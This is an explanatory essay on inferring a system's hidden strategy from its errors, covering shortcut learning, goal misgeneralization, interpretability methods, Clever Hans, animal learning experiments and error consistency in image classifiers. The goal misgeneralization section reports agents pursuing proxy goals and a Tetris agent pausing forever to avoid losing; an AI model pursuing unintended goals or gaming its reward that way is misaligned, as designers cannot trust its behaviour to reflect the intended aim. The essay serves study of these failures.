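# Inferring a model's hidden strategy from the structure of its mistakes

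## Why accuracy does not reveal how a system solves a task

When nobody can observe how an animal, a person or a machine reasons through a task, investigators can try to infer its strategy from its errors. They record which problems it gets wrong, which wrong answers it gives and how its answers change on specially built test items, then work back to a procedure that would produce that pattern. Psychologists developed this approach for animals and people. Machine learning researchers now apply it to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of numerical weights adjusted during training, not from a procedure written by a programmer. A test score measures only how often a network is right, and a network can be right for reasons that no longer hold outside the laboratory.

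### Decision rule, strategy and goal

Mergesort and quicksort are two standard ways of sorting a list of numbers. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Quicksort picks one number as a pivot, moves everything smaller to its left and everything larger to its right, and then does the same within each side. Given the same numbers, both always return the same list. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (Noson Yanofsky, 2010) distinguishes between programs, algorithms and functions. Two people's versions of mergesort are different programs for the same algorithm, while mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms for the same function.

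In machine learning, a decision rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and a strategy is the procedure that produces the outputs. Mergesort and quicksort use different strategies to implement the same decision rule, so when they run to the end, their output doesn't reveal which program produced it. The difference becomes visible if they are stopped early. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4, mergesort stopped before its final merge leaves 1, 2, 5, 8, 3, 4, 6, 7, where each half is sorted. Quicksort stopped after one pass around the pivot 5 leaves something like 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 7, 6, where the numbers before the 5 are smaller and the numbers after it are larger. Both lists are wrong, and an observer could tell from either one which program had been running.

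An agent is a system that acts in an environment step after step. Its goal is the outcome at which its behaviour aims, and it may have many strategies for reaching that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a deliberately minimal definition, under which behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as doing that task well. This definition does not require an inner representation of the goal or anything like a desire, and it allows several goals to fit the same behaviour.

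That last point holds for strategies too, and it is the central difficulty. Call it the many-to-one problem: many strategies fit the same behaviour. For simple networks a line of algebra is enough to show it. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. Choose any invertible matrix G, replace W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹, and the output is

W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x,

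exactly as before, although the activity in the middle layer has changed. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that such networks, identical in what they compute, can differ in how badly noise disrupts them.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull, but one came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from conventional training towards that picture. Internally, the evolved network built the image from reusable parts, whereas the conventional one scattered the same regularities over disconnected pieces. No test item could distinguish the two, because the picture already shows each network's output for every possible input.

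*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says that inferring an algorithm from behaviour alone is difficult, though not necessarily impossible, and that neural activity alone rarely reveals it either. Investigators can usually distinguish candidate strategies by testing more items, because the strategies agree only on the items already tested.

### Shortcuts and diagnostic trials

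Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three score equally well on new pictures made the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had relied on position.

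This strategy is a shortcut, which works on the training data and on standard test data but fails when an accidental regularity disappears. The rearranged pictures were out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trace much confusion about such networks to an unstated assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. People sort stars from moons by shape, but a network's high score on the same task doesn't show that it uses shape too.

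A claim about which strategy a system uses can be tested with a diagnostic trial, a test item on which the candidate strategies would produce different responses. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) reports such trials on a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or right target according to a verbal instruction. In the training demonstrations, a purple cup with a blue towel behind it always went left, and a green cup without the towel always went right. A control network could therefore succeed by following the instruction or by ignoring it and going by the scene. Two control networks built on different vision-language models both succeeded on 100% of ordinary trials. When each scene was paired with the opposite instruction, one network went by the scene every time. The other did so on 27.5% of trials, carried out the instruction on 47.5%,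 and failed in some other way on the rest. These figures come from one training run per network and twenty trials for each pairing, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the two networks is hard to attribute to chance.

A shortcut need not produce wrong answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model agent on factual questions, which call for web search, and mathematics problems, which call for running code. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like web-index metadata. When the researchers later added the tag to grade-school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so grading the answers alone would have barely revealed the shortcut.

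### Goal misgeneralization

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent may earn that reward while pursuing something that merely coincided with it. For example, a game character may learn to run to the end of a level because the coin was always there. In goal misgeneralization, the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

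An example from Shah and colleagues shows the difference between competently pursuing the wrong goal and lacking the ability to reach the right one. They tested an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training a partner bot often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this one too, steering skilfully around obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, even though it could observe its recent rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, because the agent could not reach the goal and its behaviour suggested no other aim.

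The two groups use slightly different criteria. Langosco and colleagues require low reward and behaviour that a goal-directed model explains better than a model of a mere mechanism. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. This stricter condition seems better for interpreting errors, because without it an agent that cannot do the task might be mistaken for one that pursues the wrong goal, but it is also harder to check. Shah and colleagues' provisional test of capability is whether a little further tuning would quickly bring out the skill.

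Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. The scoring was at fault in that case, because pausing satisfied it. The sphere agent's reward was correct throughout, but it was compatible with two goals, "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner", as long as the partner knew the order.

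*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls the unintended goal a proxy goal. A training situation is non-distinguishing if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so it can never teach the agent to drop the proxy. In distinguishing situations, the best behaviour for the proxy can fall short on the true goal, which makes them in effect diagnostic trials for goals. Suppose distinguishing situations make up a fraction α of training, and total reward per situation runs from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If one situation in a hundred distinguishes the goals, an agent with the wrong goal can finish training within 0.01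 of the best possible average.

### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the network

Behavioural researchers can compare which items two systems get wrong. If the systems are equally accurate but fail on different items, they probably work differently. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects this comparison for agreement expected by chance. Researchers can also look at which wrong answers a system gives, using a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each answer. A network that mistakes cats for dogs probably uses different information from one that mistakes cats for sofas. Researchers can also alter the stimulus. A cue-conflict test gives one item two cues that point to different answers, as in the robot trials, and a suppression test removes or degrades a cue and measures how much accuracy falls. Much of this has precedents in animal research, including the case of the counting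 horse Clever Hans and signature testing, which compares minds by their characteristic errors, biases and limits.

Researchers can also study a neural network from the inside, since every internal number is open to inspection. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations in its weights and activations (the values its units take on for a given input). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

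A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity, such as an object's position, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so they are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not reliable for confirming them. In the robot study, Gerigk and colleagues devised a training method that made networks attend more to the instruction. It completely removed the shortcut in several networks, yet probes could still read from the image features which task the scene had been paired with.

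Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in particular activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and word position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the change in this context. If the answer is still Rome, the relevant information was elsewhere. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists several assumptions behind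 patching, including that the patched components account for all the causal pathways and that the patch does not activate an otherwise dormant circuit.

### Weighing one strategy against another

An observed response is evidence for strategy A over strategy B if it is more probable when the system uses A than when it uses B.

Suppose that on a diagnostic trial strategy A predicts "left" and strategy B predicts "right", and that the system departs from its own strategy 10% of the time. If the system answers "left", that response had a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, where it would be a slip, so it favours A by 9 to 1. Three independent "left" responses on such trials favour A by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, while two lefts and a right favour A by 9 to 1. These ratios multiply the investigator's prior odds, so someone who had thought B a hundred times more likely than A would favour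 A by only about 7 to 1 after three lefts.

On an ordinary trial, both strategies predict "left", so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1. A thousand such trials leave the odds unchanged, which is why high accuracy on a standard test provides so little evidence about strategy.

The calculation in the example requires the answers to be independent. Many networks always return the same answer to the same item, so showing one picture three times still yields only 9 to 1. The calculation also treats the 10% of departures as random slips that are equally likely on every item. Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, show how this assumption fails for the recognition heuristic, the idea that people asked which of two cities is larger pick the one they have heard of. People's choices often match the heuristic more than 80% of the time.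 But the mismatches cluster on the pairs where it gives the wrong answer, which random slips would not do, so these people must be using some further knowledge.

A worse limit is that the calculation ranks only the strategies on the list, and more data do not fix this. Moshagen and Hilbig simulated people choosing between two options using four yes-or-no cues, then used a standard procedure to sort them among three candidate strategies: weigh all the cues, count them equally, or go by the best cue that separates the options. With 10% random error, the procedure correctly classified at least 97.9% of the simulated users of each strategy. They also simulated a fourth strategy that was not on the list, which was to choose the first option to reach three positive cues. The procedure assigned about 85% of these data sets to a listed strategy, split almost evenly between weighing all the cues and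 going by the best one, and nearly always with a clear margin over the runner-up.

This happened because the unlisted strategy made the same choices as both of those candidates on two of the three kinds of item and guessed on the third. Its choices therefore differed from either candidate's about 23% of the time on average, which looks like somewhat careless execution and is below the 30% at which the procedure would have rejected a candidate. Moshagen and Hilbig propose first testing whether each candidate fits the data in absolute terms, with errors spread evenly over the kinds of item, and only then ranking those that pass. This correctly left 95.5% of the data sets from the unlisted strategy unclassified, but it also rejected between 5.7% and 10.3% of data sets that did come from a listed strategy.

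Even a strategy with a good absolute fit is only a candidate. In the example with three "left" responses, if a strategy C that nobody had thought of also predicts "left" on those trials, the responses favor it over B by the same 729 to 1 and don't distinguish it from A. Telling A and C apart requires a new trial on which their predictions differ or, if they never differ, another kind of measurement, such as response times or an examination of the system's internals.

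## How animal researchers read strategies from errors

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans seemed able to add, read and work out the day of the week for a given date. He answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot, and investigators found no trickery by his owner and teacher, Mr von Osten. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that revealed the horse's method.

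Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 8% of 49 tests right when he had to tap the number on a card that nobody else present could see, and 98% of 42 tests right when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans answered 3 of 31 problems correctly this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the problems knowing the totals. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference.

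He then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of 56 tests correctly when the questioner was in view and 6% of 35 tests when he was hidden. In another 11 tests, Hans strained so hard to look round that Pfungst could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Pfungst had been unable to tell in 39 of 108 tests, and Hans had got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as ones in which the horse could not see, which made sight appear unnecessary and shows why a diagnostic trial is useful only if the experimenter knows that the manipulation worked.

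Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. After posing a problem, they bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

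The horse's mistakes fitted this account and were hard to explain as arithmetic. In one series where von Osten did not know the number on the card, Hans tapped 14 for 8, 8 for 4, 17 for 10 and 9 for 3, errors too large to be simple miscounts. The wrong answers also varied with the questioner. Von Osten, who concentrated hard, usually got very high numbers when he didn't know the answer, while 13 of the 17 answers Hans gave Count zu Castell, a less practised questioner, were 2, 3 or 4.

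Even the small errors depended on the questioner. A Mr Schillings questioned Hans in two series of tests, knowing the answers both times. In the first he was concentrating well, and Hans made 4 errors in 31 tests, each one tap too few. In the second he was nervous and distracted, and 16 of the 40 answers were one tap too many, while one was one tap too few. Pfungst attributed the difference to tense questioners moving too early and slack ones too late. A horse that counted badly would have no reason to switch from undercounting to overcounting when Schillings lost his concentration.

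Hans's admirers had noticed these errors too. They took an answer that was off by one as a slip in tapping out a correct result, and one authority on teaching thought that answers like 2 + 2 = 3 might be humour. Any single mistake could be explained in these ways. The alternative, that Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements, became convincing only when Pfungst compared errors across questioners and conditions. He also found seven records of Hans being right when the questioner was wrong. He attributed four of them, with varying confidence, to a late head movement that happened to cancel the questioner's mistake, and thought the other three were too poorly documented to explain.

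### Systematic behaviour at chance

Hans's errors depended on the people around him, but a rat learning a new task may make errors that follow a rule of its own. In a typical discrimination experiment, a rat repeatedly chooses between two alleys, and the food is always in the one marked by a cue, such as a light or a hurdle. The experimenter moves the cue from side to side in an irregular order. At first the rat finds the food about half the time, which looks like guessing.

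Karl Lashley, who had trained several hundred rats on such problems, suspected that they were doing something more orderly but had no objective way to record it. In 1932, Krechevsky set out to provide one in *On the Pre-Solution Period in Learning*, using rats that had to learn to use a hurdle as their cue. Most of the rats responded systematically before they solved the problem, for example by always choosing one side or by alternating between sides. Krechevsky called these patterns "hypotheses" and described the rat as trying solutions and abandoning those that failed.

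An invented sequence of eight trials shows how the choices reveal the pattern. L and R stand for left and right, and an asterisk marks an error.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | L | R | R | L | R | R | L | L |
| Position habit (always right) | R* | R | R | R* | R | R | R* | R* |
| Alternation | L | R | L* | R* | L* | R | L | R* |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | L | L* | R | R* | L* | R | R* | L |

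A rat that follows win-stay, lose-shift returns to the same side after finding food there and switches sides after finding none. All three rats score four out of eight, which is what a rat would average by guessing. But the rat with the position habit errs whenever the food is on the left, and the win-stay, lose-shift rat errs whenever the food changes sides. The alternating rat's errors depend on whether the trial number is odd or even. All three rats get trial 4 wrong, so that trial doesn't help the observer tell them apart. Trial 2 separates the win-stay, lose-shift rat from the others, and trial 3 separates the alternating rat.

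Real animals may switch from one pattern to another or sometimes choose at random. Harry Harlow met this difficulty in his work on "learning sets", the improvement that monkeys show over a long series of similar problems. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews this research. Each problem offered a new pair of objects, one of which always had food under it. On the first eight problems, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time. On the last 112 of 344 problems, they did so over 90% of the time. Harlow found four systematic tendencies in their errors. One was to confuse the object with its position, which he measured by counting the extra errors on the trial where the correct object first changed sides.

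Harlow could not say what share of the choices each tendency controlled. Marvin Levine's 1959 model was designed to estimate those shares, and included the correct solution alongside the error-producing patterns. The algebra is easiest to see in a simplified, invented case. Suppose that objects A and B swap sides after every trial, that the food is under B, and that a monkey has wrongly chosen A, on the left, on trial 1. Its next two choices can form four patterns:

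- B then A keeps to the left side, as a position preference would.
- A then A keeps to the same object, as an object preference would.
- B then B is the correct solution, which is to drop the object that had no food and stay with the one that did.
- A then B fits none of these.

A monkey choosing at random produces each pattern a quarter of the time. Suppose the four patterns occur on 30%, 20%, 40% and 10% of such problems. Only random responding produces the last pattern, so its 10% is a quarter of the random share, which is therefore 40%. Subtracting 10 points from each of the others leaves 20% for the position preference, 10% for the object preference and 30% for the correct solution. Levine tested his model by estimating the shares from some response patterns and predicting how often other patterns would occur. Medin reports that the predictions generally matched quite well, and that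 in monkeys only position preference, object preference, the correct solution and random responding had shares above zero.

This kind of analysis can help explain why one group learns faster than another. *Visual discrimination learning in spontaneously hypertensive (SHR) and Wistar normotensive rats* (1995) used a program called "The Thinking Rat" to look for such patterns in the choices of two strains learning to choose by colour. All the rats began by responding to position. The hypertensive rats, which learned the task better, abandoned position and began responding to colour sooner.

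### Spence's reply

Kenneth Spence accepted that rats fall into position habits but denied that these habits showed the rats were trying out solutions. He thought learning was gradual from the first trial. *An experimental test of the Lashley hypothesis of selective attention* (Johns, 1960) quotes Spence's 1936 account, in which each reward strengthens the tendency to approach the correct cue until that tendency outweighs the animal's attraction to anything else in the situation.

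A small calculation shows how such a process can look like a hypothesis followed by a sudden insight. Suppose food is always behind a black door, which is on the right on odd trials and on the left on even trials, with a white door on the other side. The rat starts with a strength of 3 for "right" and 0 for "left", "black" and "white". It chooses the door whose side and colour have the larger total strength. Finding food adds 1 to the strength of both the chosen side and the chosen colour, and finding none subtracts 1 from each.

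This rat goes right on the first five trials and is wrong on trials 2 and 4. "Right" gains one unit on the odd trials and loses one on the even trials, so it stays at 3 or 4. "Black" climbs to 3 and "white" falls to −2. On trial 6, the black door on the left totals 0 + 3 = 3 and the white door on the right totals 4 − 2 = 2, so the rat goes left for the first time. It never makes another mistake, whichever side the black door is on. An observer would record that the rat abruptly dropped a position hypothesis, although each strength had changed by only one unit at a time.

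Some researchers took sudden solutions as a sign of a different learning process. Spence (1938), in *Gradual Versus Sudden Solutions to Discrimination Problems*, cites Wolfgang Köhler's claim that learning is probably quite different when the solution comes suddenly. *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, lists deriving seemingly sudden solutions from continuous learning as one of Spence's main contributions.

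The two accounts do differ on what a rat learns about the correct cue while it is following a position habit. Lashley held that it learns nothing relevant, because it is not yet responding to that cue, whereas Spence held that it is learning all along. Spence therefore suggested reversing the rewards before the rat shows any sign of solving the problem, for example by making white correct instead of black. The reversal should slow the rat in learning the new correct cue if Spence was right, but have no effect if Lashley was.

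Johns reviews the results. McCulloch and Pratt (1934) had already trained rats to choose between a lighter and a heavier tray by pulling strings, and found that early rewards for the wrong tray slowed later learning roughly in proportion to the errors the rats made in that period. Krechevsky ran the test in 1938 with rows and columns of small squares. Twenty trials with the rewards reversed did no measurable harm, but forty led to significantly more errors. Spence and Krechevsky each explained the result that conflicted with his own view. Spence argued that rats on this apparatus needed more than twenty trials before they looked at the patterns properly, and Krechevsky argued that forty trials were enough to take them past the guessing stage.

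In 1945 Spence gave rats a firm position habit first, and only then introduced black and white with different rewards. The rats learned the reversed problem more slowly than a control group, so they had apparently learned something about colour while still choosing by side. Ehrenfreund obtained similar results in 1948 with upright and inverted triangles, in the conditions where the rats could be expected to see the difference as they chose. Lashley continued to hold that an animal already set to respond to one feature learns nothing about others, citing an experiment in which four rats first learned to go by size and then had 200 further trials with shape as an added cue. (Associative theorists later derived a related effect, called blocking, from gradual learning.)

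On balance, this evidence favours Spence's account of the early trials, though attention may also limit what an animal learns. Krechevsky's finding holds either way, because the rats did have position habits. His data showed which rule they followed at that stage, which was to go right or to alternate, but not what process produced it.

The same problem came up with Harlow's monkeys. Medin points out that monkeys can learn to abandon an object that has just earned them food. Theories in which the animal selects among hypotheses can easily explain this, but theories in which reward automatically strengthens the choice that preceded it have difficulty explaining it. Medin also built a model without abstract rules, in which the monkey scans the available objects and positions and picks the one with the highest expected reward. In computer simulations, the model produced a pattern of errors quite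 similar to that of real monkeys, so we can't tell from Harlow's error patterns whether monkeys select among hypotheses or choose by expected reward.

### Going to a place or making a turn

In the experiments above, researchers found a pattern in the animals' choices during ordinary training. The cross-maze test instead adds a trial on which two strategies lead to different arms. The maze is shaped like a plus sign. Suppose a rat always starts from the south arm and finds food in the east arm. It could be using landmarks in the room to go to the food's location, or it could be turning right. Both strategies succeed every time. The experimenter then starts the rat from the north arm. A rat that goes to the location still heads east, which now requires a left turn, while a rat that repeats its right turn ends up in the west arm. Researchers later used the same logic to test image classifiers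 with cue-conflict pictures.

In *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine differentially affects expression of place*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) combined this test with injections into the brain. They trained rats for 14 days, four trials a day, and gave one test trial from the opposite arm on each of days 8 and 16. Three minutes before each test trial, they injected the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus with either harmless saline or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences nerve cells.

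| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | place | turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | place | place |

The saline rats changed strategy with further training, although the food never moved and going to its place would still have worked. Training records could not have revealed this change, because both strategies lead to the same arm from the usual start. On day 16 the saline rats behaved as if they knew only a turn, yet rats with the caudate nucleus silenced went to the correct place. The rats had kept their knowledge of the place while the turning habit controlled their behaviour, which the test trial alone could not show. On day 8, silencing the hippocampus left rats with no preference, which suggests that the turning habit had not yet formed.

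A single test trial is weak evidence of an individual rat's strategy. Each rat chooses once between two arms, so a rat choosing at random has an even chance of looking like a place learner. "No preference" describes the group, and the conclusions are based on differences between groups.

### Whether an action depends on its result

A rat might press a lever for food because it wants that food, or because earlier rewards have made pressing a habit. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the food stays attractive. Outcome devaluation distinguishes them by making the food unattractive after training.

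Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then created an aversion to one food by making the rats ill after they ate it. This was the food earned by pressing for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything.

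The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not discover by pressing that the lever now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned about the food. The control rats had also been ill, so general sickness or a dislike of the apparatus could not explain the difference. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

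This is the closest of these animal experiments to a diagnostic trial for a goal, because it changes the value of the outcome but not the action or the surroundings. A negative result is harder to interpret. In later experiments, rats that had learned to press for food while hungry did not press less when tested after being well fed, unless they had previously eaten that food when they were not hungry. A rat that keeps pressing may still be trying to get the food, but not have learned that the food is worth less when the rat is full. An experimenter who saw only the continued pressing might wrongly conclude that it was a habit.

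### Signature testing and its critics

In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) generalise this method into a programme for comparing people, animals and machines. Because of the many-to-one problem, they propose concentrating on characteristic errors and biases instead of "success testing", which checks whether a subject can solve a set problem. For instance, learning that two systems both tend to forget the middle items of a list is more informative than learning that they remember lists equally well.

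Marta Halina made a related argument in *Philosophy of Science* in 2022. A powerful enough form of associative learning, in which experience strengthens or weakens links between events, can account for success on standard tests of causal reasoning. Success on another such test would therefore do little to show which of the two an animal is using, and Halina argued that researchers should also test for errors and limits.

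Associative learning has often been the default explanation in these disputes. Morgan's Canon is the traditional principle that psychologists should prefer explanations that appeal to "lower" mental faculties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* sets out the objections to it, including that nobody has a clear way to rank explanations as higher or lower. The entry also describes a debate about whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know, or only follow learned rules about behaviour. Defenders of the first view complain that the second needs a new rule for every new experiment, and that its proponents supply the rule only after seeing the result. That complaint seems fair, because an explanation that could have fit any result gains no support from the one that occurred.

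In *Old ideas, new twist*, Sepehr Razavi raises two objections to signature testing. First, it is less new than it sounds, because some of the best existing studies of apes already narrow down the possible explanations in this way. Pfungst's experiments support this objection. Second, it may not overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem. Razavi seems to be right about this too, because two different processes may share their errors as well as their successes, as Medin's simulated monkeys and the real ones did.

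An error may also come from something other than the ability under test. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests can lead researchers to deny an ability a subject has, as well as to credit one it lacks. Their animal example is a test of whether dogs understand that hidden objects still exist. The experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Researchers later found that the container was distracting the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Other tests suggest that dogs do have the ability.

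Voudouris and colleagues see the same risk in tests of language models. These models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. That can make a sum like 100100100 + 999999 hard for reasons unrelated to whether the model understands addition, and models did much better when researchers reduced this tokenization problem. Researchers therefore need a control condition to explain a failure, just as they do to explain a success.

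Comparison with people introduces a further bias. Buckner (2021, *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Critics of neural networks point out, for example, that the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million practice games, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that human learning also draws on far more examples than people commonly suppose.

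Buckner and Voudouris and colleagues also disagree about image classifiers that change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice. Voudouris and colleagues compare these networks to Clever Hans because they rely mostly on superficial textures and patterns. Buckner argues that the new answer may sometimes be correct. If so, it is a mistake only by the standard of what people see, and it shows that the network differs from human vision but not that it has missed a real pattern in the image.

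## Do people and image classifiers fail on the same pictures?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as dog or car. On many sets of pictures, neural networks now do this at least as accurately as people. To find out whether networks also recognise objects the way people do, researchers have looked at whether both get the same pictures wrong.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced the usual measure, error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy*. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters. They also drew on the psychologist David Green, who argued in the 1960s that theories of perception should predict people's responses to individual stimuli, not only their average performance.

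### Calculating error consistency

Suppose two systems classify the same pictures, and an investigator records only whether each system was right or wrong on each picture. The observed agreement is the share of pictures that both systems got right or both got wrong.

Accurate systems agree often even if their methods have nothing in common. If two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ make their errors independently, they are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement expected by chance is therefore

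expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Two systems that are each 95% accurate will agree on 90.5% of pictures by chance alone. Error consistency takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A κ of 1 means the systems fail on exactly the same pictures, and independent errors would produce a κ of 0. If κ is negative, each system tends to succeed where the other fails.

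Suppose two systems, A and B, are each right on 120 of 160 pictures (75%) and agree on 130. The table shows how many pictures fall into each combination of right and wrong, with the number expected from independent errors in brackets.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 105 (90) | 15 (30) |
| A wrong | 15 (30) | 25 (10) |

The observed agreement is 130/160 = 0.8125. The expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, so κ = 0.1875/0.375 = 0.5. With this few pictures, κ for two independent, equally accurate systems will vary by chance, falling between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of such comparisons.

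κ has a lower maximum when the two systems differ in accuracy. If one is 95% accurate and the other 55%, they make 5 and 45 mistakes on 100 pictures. Even if the second system gets wrong every picture that the first does, they still disagree on the other 40, so the observed agreement cannot exceed 0.60. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.545, so κ can be at most 0.055/0.455, or about 0.12. This limit applies even if both systems use the same method and one sees the pictures less clearly. If one system makes no mistakes, κ is zero when the other makes any and undefined when the other makes none.

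### Sixteen networks and ten people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared sixteen networks with ten people who had classified the same altered pictures in an earlier experiment. The pictures were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The networks had all learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ranged from AlexNet, built in 2012, to networks with many more layers. A smaller comparison, with two people, used ordinary photographs.

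On all three sets of altered pictures, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network of a different design. The κ between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and cue-conflict images, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet agreed with people no more than the others did. On silhouettes, the more accurate networks did agree more with people. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

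Part of this result follows from the networks' poor accuracy. On the line drawings, people were right 87% of the time on average and the networks 23%, which limits κ to about 0.09. On the cue-conflict images, where the right answer was the shape, the averages were about 78% and 18%, and the maximum κ was about 0.12. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a κ of 0.068 with people on these images, more than half the maximum its accuracy allowed. People had a κ of 0.331 with one another, but their maximum was higher. The gap in accuracy is good evidence that the networks handled these pictures differently from people, but the low κ adds little to that evidence. On silhouettes, the average accuracies would have allowed a κ of at least 0.4.

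The measure is more informative when two networks are equally accurate. CORnet-S is a network that its designers presented as the best current model of the visual pathway primates use to recognise objects, partly because its activity predicted the firing of monkeys' neurons well. It and ResNet-50 both had an accuracy of 18% on the cue-conflict images. CORnet-S's κ with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so its mistakes on these images matched those of an ordinary network much more closely than those of people.

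In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) reanalysed the line-drawing data and confirmed that κ was low where accuracies differed widely. They also questioned the high agreement among networks. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 fine categories, including many breeds of dog, so Geirhos and colleagues had averaged the probabilities of all the fine categories within each broad one. Qian and colleagues found that this conversion strongly biased the networks towards some answers. Two networks that overuse the answer "dog" will both be right on the dogs and wrong on many other pictures, even if their methods differ.

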